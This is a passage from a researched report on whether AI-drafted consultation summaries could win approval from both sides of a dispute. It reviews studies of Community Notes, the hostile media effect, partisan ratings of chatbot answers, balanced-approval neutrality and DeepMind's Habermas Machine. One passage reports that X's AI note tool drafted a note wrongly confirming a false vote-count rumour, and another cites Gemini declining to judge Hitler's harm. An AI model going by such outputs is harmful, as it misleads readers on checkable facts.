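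The positions match real political divisions. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and about the same share of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. In each of the 13 countries they examined, the line roughly followed the main political divide, although in Japan and Brazil it also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

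But Community Notes places raters on only one line, so a group that disagrees with people on both ends about something else gets no separate protection, much like Black voters in Detroit under Michigan's cross-party rule. A single line could also miss one of the disputes in a consultation with more than two sides.

### What happened when the majority rule ended

In *Birdwatch*, Twitter's researchers used surveys to compare the new algorithm with the old rule. People with different party loyalties were more likely to agree that the notes the new algorithm selected were helpful. People who saw such notes were also less likely to share the misleading post.

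In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it to see whether the new rule changed the raters themselves. They used data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The score for how neatly contributors divided into two hostile camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but they followed camp lines less closely.

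A banner in the rating form had told contributors that the majority no longer decided, so some of them may have adapted to the new rule. The system was also growing and changing in other ways at the time, and the study cannot separate these causes. The same pattern appeared among people who had contributed in both periods, so newcomers alone do not explain it.

There is less evidence that the notes improved. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.155). An acceptance rule that requires support from both sides may make reviewers behave less like a bloc, but it is less certain that the text would improve.

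### How often the two sides agree

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that only 12% of notes arguing that a post was misleading became public. Raters agreed that a further 2.8% were unhelpful, and the other 85.2% never received a verdict. Meta publishes a smaller share of its notes, about 6%, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

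Many of the unresolved notes may have lacked raters. About 17% of all notes received fewer than five ratings, the minimum for a verdict. Others had plenty of ratings, but mainly from one side. X puts both kinds in the same category, "Needs More Ratings" (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*). The 85.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a panel would deadlock, because every panel member would have to vote.

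Comparing topics is more informative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at notes about four elections, from a month before each vote to a week after it, and compared them with all notes in the same country and period.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
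| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Election notes appeared less often than notes in general in all four countries, and less than half as often in the United States. Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared 39% of the time, probably because no political camp has a reason to defend a scam. Well-known political accounts were especially hard to correct. Notes appeared on 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts and on less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign. These figures exclude deleted posts, and the true rates may be higher because users delete a post more often once a note appears on it.

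Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system, by design, moderates polarising content too little. The design does make one-sided notes less likely to appear, but the election figures do not show how many of the unpublished notes were good. People may write more careless or argumentative notes during an election, which would partly justify a lower publication rate.

Published notes are often accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, a 2025 paper, cites a test in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 98% of them accurate. But in early 2025, half of published notes appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. This delay would matter less in a consultation that lasts for months than on a social network.

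The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) suggests that people's trust in the notes may depend on how rarely they deal with controversial subjects, which it calls a "paradox of consensus". If notes appeared more often on divisive posts, more people would see one they disliked and might stop trusting the system. A two-sided panel could have the same difficulty, because a government would most want its approval for consultations on divisive subjects, where approval would be hardest to get.

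### A false claim about votes in Los Angeles

In June 2026, Community Notes had to deal with a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary that anyone could check. Posts on X said that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, the leading conservative candidate. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had loaded totals for one group of candidates a minute before those for Pratt's group, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. County records contradicted the rumour, and the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles publicly called it false.

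In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, often with links to official results, but none of the 60 appeared. According to a tracking tool at Toronto Metropolitan University, nearly all the notes had enough ratings but no consensus.

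DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact. This is an inference, because she did not report how each side voted. Some raters may have found a particular note badly written or unnecessary, but that probably doesn't explain why fifty accurate notes stalled, and many of Pratt's supporters had already decided that the count was fraudulent.

The rule also kept out eight notes that defended the rumour, so it did not favour false notes over true ones. But when raters don't agree on a note, readers see only the original post, and in this case millions of people saw a false claim with no correction.

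A veto over single sentences could likewise keep an accurate figure, such as the 70% of respondents who oppose a proposal, out of a consultation summary. A government could prevent this by publishing checked counts whatever the panel decides, and letting the panel vote only on how the summary describes the arguments. Reviewers could still challenge a count, but only with evidence.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

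Raters can keep rating a note after it becomes public, so it can lose its status and disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that appeared between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health disappeared more often, and notes on posts about science or the economy less often.

Publishing a note increased the number of ratings it received by 39%, or by 90% if the note later disappeared. After publication, ratings became more favourable among people who usually agreed with the note's author and less favourable among those who usually disagreed. When the researchers removed the opponents' post-publication ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They concluded that partisan or strategic rating explained the disappearances better than poor quality did.

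That test is weaker than it sounds. Removing a note's critics will tend to raise its score whether or not their criticism was fair. Some notes also reach the threshold because a few early ratings happen to be favorable, then drop back as more people rate them, which would happen even if everyone were honest. The study offers better evidence of partisanship in its finding that, after publication, opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources.

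X now collects extra ratings on some notes that qualify for display before it shows them, and locks a note's status after two weeks. A panel could vote once, by a deadline, before anyone outside had seen the text. If officials published a draft while reviewers were still voting, each side's supporters could press their own reviewers to change their minds.

### Notes written by AI

Purnell, of the American think tank R Street Institute, examined the first seven months of AI-written notes, from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. People rated these notes, and the same algorithm scored them.

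| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Political notes that appeared | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Found helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Unfavourable ratings that called the note incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% |

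AI notes were about twice as likely to be displayed as human ones, and nearly three times as likely on politics. The two groups are not quite comparable, though. AI accounts can write only about posts they consider misleading, while 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Excluding those notes raises the human success rate to only 10.8%, so they explain little of the gap.

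Selection may explain more of it. An AI account must submit 50 trial notes and pass quality checks before it can publish. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published, 5 failed the checks and the rest dropped out, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Human contributors qualify by rating other people's notes well, so X does not test their writing first. AI writers may also have chosen easier posts within each topic. The 88.8% in the table excludes notes that the algorithm held back because their support was one-sided, which are the failures that matter most to a two-sided panel.

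Still, these results suggest that AI can write short political texts that people on both sides accept. Tone seems to be one reason, because critics complained about bias much less often when AI had written the note, but they were just as likely to call it incorrect. This is worrying for consultation summaries because a neutral tone could help both sides approve a text that misreports the submissions.

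X's AI tool, which drafts notes for experienced contributors to edit, made such an error with the Los Angeles rumour. On one of the most popular posts, its first draft stated that the results did "show a batch where Spencer Pratt received no additional votes", and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The tool had confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking what it meant. Later versions were accurate, but no version reached consensus.

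*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) calculates a separate note term for each version of these jointly written notes. Officials could likewise have a panel rate each draft of a summary to see whether a revision gained support on one side only by losing it on the other.

### Blocking and manipulation

Organised groups have already tried to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that became public about three hours after someone proposed it. The owner of a Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its public status. The report does not prove that the subscribers caused this, and many notes disappear without a campaign against them. But the researchers found at least twenty other such appeals on that channel and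 one other.

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to find out how many dishonest raters Community Notes could withstand. They invented 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they knew which notes were truly helpful, and ran X's own code on the ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, every note the system published was unhelpful.

X's code includes a filter that removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final verdicts. It worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, their ratings had changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer flagged them as unusual.

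The 12% figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the real system has not collapsed in this way. More troubling, the algorithm missed many helpful notes even when every simulated rater was honest. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in every condition tested, and more than 80% did when some raters were much more lenient than others.

Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, studied the opposite danger, in which a coordinated group makes a poor note look as if both sides support it. They ran the experiment offline, using real ratings from January 2025. Up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. This is an upper estimate for the core of the algorithm, because the calculation left out X's other safeguards, including checks for accounts that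 repeatedly act together.

A group can target a note because contributors can rate any note they come across. X responded by calculating a second score from only the ratings it requests on particular notes, through notifications and a special feed. It blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. A group then gains little by rushing to rate a note, because X will not have asked most of its members. The researchers estimate that if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts.

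Asking a random sample of contributors protects better against false agreement than against obstruction. If a large share of one side sincerely rejects a correct note, the sample will show the same rejection. The Los Angeles notes could have failed even if nobody had organised to block them.

### A small named panel instead of an anonymous crowd

A government running a panel of twenty people could count approvals on each side and would not need X's algorithm. The algorithm infers sides from long rating histories, while officials would know from the start which reviewers represented which side. Anybody could check the count. It would also be easier to defend to reviewers, because a vote against a summary could never help it pass. Selvam and colleagues found that on X, in rare cases, a rating of "not helpful" can raise a note's score.

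Officials would have to make sure that reviewers really belonged to the side they claimed. X relies on how people have rated in the past, which is harder to fake than a declaration, though Selvam and colleagues showed that it can be faked. Besides reading applicants' own submissions, a government could ask them to rate a few sentences from an old consultation summary before appointing them, and check whether the two sides responded differently.

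Every panel member would also have to vote, which may matter a great deal. In one of Truong and colleagues' simulations, 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones, compared with more than 40% when ratings were sparse. The simulations differed in other respects, so missing ratings may not account for the whole difference. But a panel would avoid the most common outcome on X, in which a note gets no verdict because too few of the right people looked at it.

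On the other hand, each vote counts for much more on a panel, where four determined people could be enough to block a summary. Statistical filters would not help, because twenty people voting on one document leave no pattern to analyse. Choosing reviewers at random from each side's respondents would work better, because an organisation that wanted to block the summary would find it hard to get four of its members onto the panel. Michigan picks its commissioners by lot for a similar reason, and X's new safeguard also relies on people who did not choose what to rate.

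Officials could also require named reviewers to give reasons. In Minnesota, campaigns withdrew most of their frivolous ballot challenges rather than defend them before a board, but nobody on X has to defend a rating. However, named reviewers are easier to pressure. A campaigner who approved an unwelcome but accurate summary might have to answer to her own organisation, while a rater on X can quietly approve a note that embarrasses her party. Officials could reduce this pressure by publishing each side's vote totals and reasons without saying who voted which way.

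X lets several notes compete for the same post, while a panel would normally get a single draft. Since AI can easily write alternatives, officials could have everyone rate four or five versions of a disputed paragraph, much as Michigan's commissioners rank rival maps when they deadlock. They could then choose the version with the highest approval on whichever side liked it less. If one version had nine approvals on the left and four on the right, and another had seven on each side, the second would win, though it had only one more approval overall. Every version would have to include the same counts and main arguments, because otherwise the one with the least content would probably win.

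## Surveys in which people on opposing sides rate the same AI answer

Asking a panel to rate several versions of a paragraph helps only if both sides can accept at least one of them. Psychologists had reason to doubt this long before AI could write the versions, because committed partisans often think that news coverage is biased against them, even when their opponents make the same complaint about the same coverage (the hostile media effect). Recent surveys about AI answers are more encouraging, but their respondents had an easier task than a two-sided panel would.

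### The hostile media effect

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and American television journalists asked how far Israel was to blame. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments from this coverage, 36 minutes in total. Of the students, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They then rated the segments from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

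| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both groups of partisans thought the coverage favoured the other side. Vallone and his colleagues offer two explanations. One is that partisans compare a report with what they believe to be true, so someone who thinks one side is plainly guilty will see an even-handed report as too kind to it. The other is that partisans notice or remember different things. The table supports the second explanation, because the two groups disagreed about how many of the references were favourable. But the groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for what the students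 thought they had seen, so both explanations seem partly right.

Both sides could reject a fair consultation summary for the same reasons. Suppose it accurately reports that respondents were split over a new road. A supporter who thinks the objections are nonsense may feel that the summary takes them too seriously, and an opponent may feel the same about the case for the road. Officials could not judge from the two rejections whether the summary was fair, although editors sometimes cite complaints from both sides in their own defence. Vallone and his colleagues had no independent measure of the coverage's fairness, and the neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group.

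Publishing a count for each theme should reduce disagreements about what a summary contains. It would not help with reviewers who judge the summary by their own view of the road. But a summary has an advantage over a news report, because it only has to reflect what respondents said, whether or not they were right. A reviewer can think an argument is foolish and still accept that 2,000 people made it. Officials could ask reviewers whether the summary matches the submissions rather than whether it is balanced.

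The effect also depends on who is reading. In pilot studies after the 1980 election, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about it. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few participants still cared. For the later Beirut study, they recruited members of pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations, and in both groups the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side. A panel of campaigners would probably be harder to satisfy than a panel of ordinary respondents, but it would also be better at noticing a missing argument.

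Readers' beliefs about the source of a text also affect whether they see it as biased. Gunther and Schmitt showed an article about genetically modified food to biotechnology researchers, who thought it was biased against such food, and to members of a cooperative that opposed it, who thought the article was biased in favor. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the two groups disagreed in this way when they believed the article came from a national newspaper, but the effect disappeared when they believed a college student had written the same words as an essay. A likely reason is that partisans worry more about a text that could influence many people. A summary written for a minister is more like the newspaper article than the essay, so reviewers may judge it more harshly than a chatbot's answer to a private question.

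### Democrats and Republicans on the slant of AI answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models 30 questions about subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without telling them which model had written each one. The participants made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

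Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans also saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Democrats in that round saw a left-wing slant in three of the five main models.

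Democrats often recognised a slant in their own favour, whereas the hostile media effect would predict that they would say the answers leaned right. Comparing two answers may have helped them notice it, since one answer can reveal what another leaves out.

The favoured side still noticed less bias than the other side did. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions*, which reports three online experiments, found a similar pattern for opinionated news. People saw less bias in programmes they agreed with than nonpartisans did, and much less than their opponents did. On a two-sided panel, most objections to a slanted sentence would therefore come from the side it hurt, although the other side might well concede the point once someone raised it.

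Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried telling the models to be neutral. Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral answered that there was no consensus and gave strong arguments for both positions. The instruction made answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and people said they trusted the neutral answers more.

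Neutral answers differ from ordinary ones in both tone and content. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested the two separately on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In their first experiment, a language model replaced emotive words with milder ones, but Republicans rated the headlines no differently. In the second, the model reframed the issue itself. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not react against the change. A panel reviewing consultation summaries might therefore achieve little if it could only soften the wording.

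Reframing is riskier in a consultation summary than in a headline. If respondents wrote that a parking charge was theft, summarizing this as "concern about affordability" might please the council's supporters but would misreport what the respondents said. The summary should probably keep the word "theft" and attribute it to the people who used it.

Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on simulated participants, using six language models to play people with the same demographic profiles as the human sample. The simulations wrongly predicted that milder wording would work, and three of the models predicted a liberal backlash that did not occur. Officials who test a draft summary on simulated partisans could be misled in the same way.

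### How maximum equal approval works

Perceived slant is a poor guide to whether people would accept a text, because an answer that refuses to discuss a subject has no slant and may satisfy nobody. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested measuring acceptance directly. He proposed that an AI should give the answer that the largest possible share of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the share equal on both sides. He called this maximum equal approval, and compared it to Wikipedia's policy of describing a dispute in terms that all the main participants can accept. He guessed that on one of the hardest questions, whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, the best possible answer might win only 20% approval from each side.

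Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the scores that the two sides give to answer y. The first step is to discard any answer that another one beats, meaning that the other scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other side. The answers that remain form a set P, known as the Pareto frontier. The answer with maximum equal approval is

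y* = arg min over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|,

which means the answer in P with the smallest gap between the two scores.

Suppose that an AI has written four answers to a question about rent control:

| Answer | Supporters' score | Opponents' score | Gap | In P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Says the issue is complicated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No |
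| Argues against rent control | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 | Yes |

The first step removes the answer that calls the issue complicated because both sides prefer the one that gives both cases, even though the two sides rate the removed answer equally. Of the remaining answers, the one that gives both cases has the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, so the formula selects it. Without the first step, the formula could select an answer that both sides disliked equally.

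The formula can still give odd results when there are only a few answers to choose from. It would rank an answer with scores of 0.60 and 0.64 from the two sides above one with scores of 0.72 and 0.61, because the gap is smaller. But the second answer does much better with one side, and the lower of its two scores is slightly above the first answer's. A panel comparing rival drafts could avoid this problem by choosing the draft with the highest score from the side that likes it less. Stray and colleagues also tried this rule, and it made almost no difference to their results.

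### What 7,434 people thought of the answers

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are divided mainly by values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they collected ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly for or against a policy. Nearly all were adapted from Reddit posts. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered every question in their own way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer to every question. The balanced answer had a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing about trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers of about 150 words each.

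Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and read one answer about each. They then rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The public dataset, PARETO, contains all 208,152 of these ratings. The table shows the average approval scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
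|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, no special instructions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, no special instructions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, no special instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answers had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, far more than any other type. Without special instructions, four of the five models scored higher with liberals. Grok scored evenly with the two sides on average, but only because it leaned left on some issues and right on others. Neither side liked its answers much.

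The figures for each issue combine ten answers of the same type, and only about 19 people on average read each answer. The study can therefore show that a type of answer works, but it provides little evidence about any single text, which is what a panel would have to judge.

Approval fell surprisingly little, by less than 10% on average, when people read a balanced answer instead of one written for their own side. But it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. A reviewer who felt that way would reject any honest summary of a consultation on the subject. Officials could reduce this risk by asking applicants whether they would accept a summary that reported their opponents' arguments accurately.

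Ratings of fairness changed even less, falling by no more than 2% on average. People thought a text arguing only for their own side was about as fair as one that gave both cases. One side's fairness rating is therefore very weak evidence of how a summary treats the other side, which is a good reason to require approval from both.

The study also supports defining sides by the issue rather than by party. Participants' positions tended to align along a left-right scale, but their views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to it. Even across four issues, most people held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. A reviewer appointed to represent a party might therefore not share its usual view of the proposal under consultation.

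### Why a score of 0.68 does not mean 68% approval

Stray and colleagues calculated the scores by turning each rating into a number: 0 for "strongly disagree", 0.25 for "disagree", 0.5 for "neither agree or disagree", 0.75 for "agree" and 1 for "strongly agree". A score is the average of these numbers, and very different groups can have the same average. Here are three ways in which ten people could produce a score of 0.60:

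| Ratings | Score | People who approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 strongly agree, 8 neither | 0.60 | 2 |
| 4 agree, 6 neither | 0.60 | 4 |
| 8 agree, 2 strongly disagree | 0.60 | 8 |

If seven of the ten had to approve, only the last group would accept the text. The balanced answers' score of 0.68 among conservatives could mean that anywhere from 36% to about 91% of them approved, so we can't tell from the published averages how often a panel would approve. Anyone could calculate the actual shares from PARETO, which would be a useful first step for a government considering a panel.

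A score above 0.60 in the later study does not show that Stray's guess about Gaza was too pessimistic. He was estimating a share of people, while the study reports averages, and Gaza was not among its 20 issues.

In a vote, officials would have to decide how to treat reviewers who neither approve nor disapprove. Counting them as a no would give indifference the same weight as opposition. It would be simpler to ask everyone a yes-or-no question and collect ratings separately to compare drafts.

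### Bland text and false balance

Stray and colleagues expect the text that does best with both sides to contain strong and honest arguments, because they think people will mark down a weak version of their own side's case as well as misleading claims by the other side. Their prediction counters an obvious objection to using approval as a test, which is that people may approve of a text because it says very little.

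This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because none of its eight types of answer was deliberately vague. The researchers leave the effect on factual accuracy to future work. Oregon's committees often agreed on a text by leaving out disputed effects, which is a reason for caution.

The opposite complaint is that equal treatment can make a bad argument look respectable. After reading a balanced answer about school vouchers, one participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Such reactions were rare. Very low ratings made up 4% of ratings of balanced answers, compared with 14% for answers that took a side. A language model identified complaints about false balance in 10% of the roughly 150 comments that accompanied these low ratings.

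It also found complaints about one-sidedness in 45% of them, even though every balanced answer gave the two sides the same space. Some of those readers may have been right, since one paragraph can make a weaker case than another of the same length. But this looks a lot like the hostile media effect in a small minority of readers.

In reply to the charge of false balance, Stray and colleagues point out that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also argue that once many people hold a view, the controversy already exists, and that a group shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy itself. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence. In his earlier essay, Stray based equal treatment on the equal dignity of people, whatever the merits of their ideas.

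Hall is more worried about where neutrality should stop. He recalls that in 2024 Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and replied that this was up to each individual. He thinks an AI should set out the main positions when a dispute turns on values, but should say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. Many consultations involve both values and evidence. For example, a consultation on charging drivers to enter a city centre is partly about values, but may also cover factual questions such as whether traffic fell after a trial.

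False balance about facts is less of a problem for a consultation summary than for a chatbot, because a summary can report that 300 people believe a phone mast will make them ill without suggesting that they are right. A summary is more likely to create false balance by obscuring how many people hold each view. In the British vaping consultation, nearly 80% of the submissions that officials kept favoured restricting disposable vapes. A summary with one paragraph for each side and no figures would have suggested an even split, and reviewers on the minority side would have had good reason to approve it.

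Stray and colleagues mention that their formula could aim for scores proportional to each side's size instead of equal scores. In a summary, it would be easier to state first how many people are on each side and then give each side's best arguments similar space.

### Rating a text with nothing to check it against

Participants in Stray's study saw only a question and an answer. The AI had supplied the arguments itself, so there were no submissions for the answer to reflect. A consultation summary could score well in a survey like this even if it credited opponents of school vouchers with a sensible argument that none of them had made and left out the one that most of them had made. Researchers have also tested summaries of real opinions, which is closer to what a panel would do.

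The participants were paid a few dollars to rate four short texts, and their ratings had no consequences. Stray's results suggest that both sides can accept some texts on very divisive subjects, but panel members might reject such texts if they could gain by doing so.

The participants were also not told which AI had written an answer. Such information can matter. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who received no message, but by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw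 the warning and the photograph. The warned group also wrote more and argued more, and became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information about policy.

Being persuaded is different from accepting a summary, but a campaign group that disliked a consultation's result could easily tell its supporters that the government's AI was biased, and panel members would hear this too. Officials could have a person write a second summary from the same material and ask the panel to vote on both before revealing which one the AI drafted.

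## Experiments in which people and AI judges grade AI summaries of public opinion

Unlike Stray's survey, in which the answers did not have to reflect anything that respondents had written, an earlier experiment at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began with real opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement that everyone in the group should be able to support. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is long out of date, so the experiment's design matters more now than its scores.

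### How the Habermas Machine works

Groups of about five UK residents considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion, usually of about 65 words. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and another, trained on rankings people had given before, predicted how each member would rank the drafts. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system ran four simulated elections, each among 16 drafts, and the members then ranked the four winners themselves.

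The members then wrote criticisms of the statement they had ranked highest overall. The machine used these criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised winner. The round took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to each other.

Both the simulated and the real elections used the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Several nearly identical drafts can't split the vote under this method, but it does not protect either side. In a group divided three to two, the three can choose the statement they all like best, whatever the other two think of it. A two-sided panel would not allow this. An earlier version of the system came closer, because its designers tried a rule that considered only the least satisfied member, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation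 Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler's team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs and had no round of criticism to help them improve their drafts. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

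A further 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than an amateur's. But their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, which are the two ratings that matter most for a consultation summary.

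The criticisms helped. In three other sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Members might have preferred the revision only because they had worked on it, so the researchers gave another 50 groups a mixture of statements, some from a machine given the criticisms and some from one that was not. The groups ranked the statements informed by the criticisms higher. This supports letting a panel send written objections back for a new draft instead of only voting yes or no.

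### How much weight the minority received

To measure the balance between majority and minority, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a vector, as Mahajan did in his audit of the Canadian report. They then placed the texts on a line from disagreement with a proposal to agreement with it, and looked for the weight w that best fitted

statement = w × minority average + (1 − w) × majority average.

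The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. The weight of its opinions was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the minority's opinions averaged −1 and the majority's +1, the first statement would be at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. The minority's criticisms therefore seem to have moved the text modestly towards its position.

This is a rough measure. People's places on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with the positions they reported. The measure also cannot distinguish a statement that sets out both cases from a vague one that falls between them, so a minority could have a weight of 0.36 in a text that gave none of the minority's reasons.

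### Agreeing with a text and finding it accurate

The experiment asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Reviewers of a consultation summary should be asked whether it reports what respondents said, which can have a different answer. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and two want to keep it at 18 because they think younger people are too easily influenced. All five might agree that schools should teach more about politics, though none of them had mentioned schools. An accurate report of their opinions would have to include both arguments about the voting age, so each member would reject one of the arguments in it.

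In the follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that common ground often involves new ideas and framings that go beyond the original opinions. A mediator is supposed to find such ideas, but a consultation summary that included them could lead a minister to believe that the public had asked for something nobody had proposed.

The process also changed people's minds. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points on average, as groups moved towards agreement. This did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. At the end of a round, participants said two-thirds of the time that the group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. This is a success for a mediator, but a government that used the same process on a consultation would be measuring support for the machine's text after people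 had read it, rather than reporting what they had submitted.

The original paper partly answers this. A group statement can describe several opinions, and people may endorse it because they consider it a fair account of a disagreement, so a text can be both accurate and widely supported. However, the machine learned from rankings of how much people agreed with each statement, so its training rewarded accuracy only when accuracy made people agree more.

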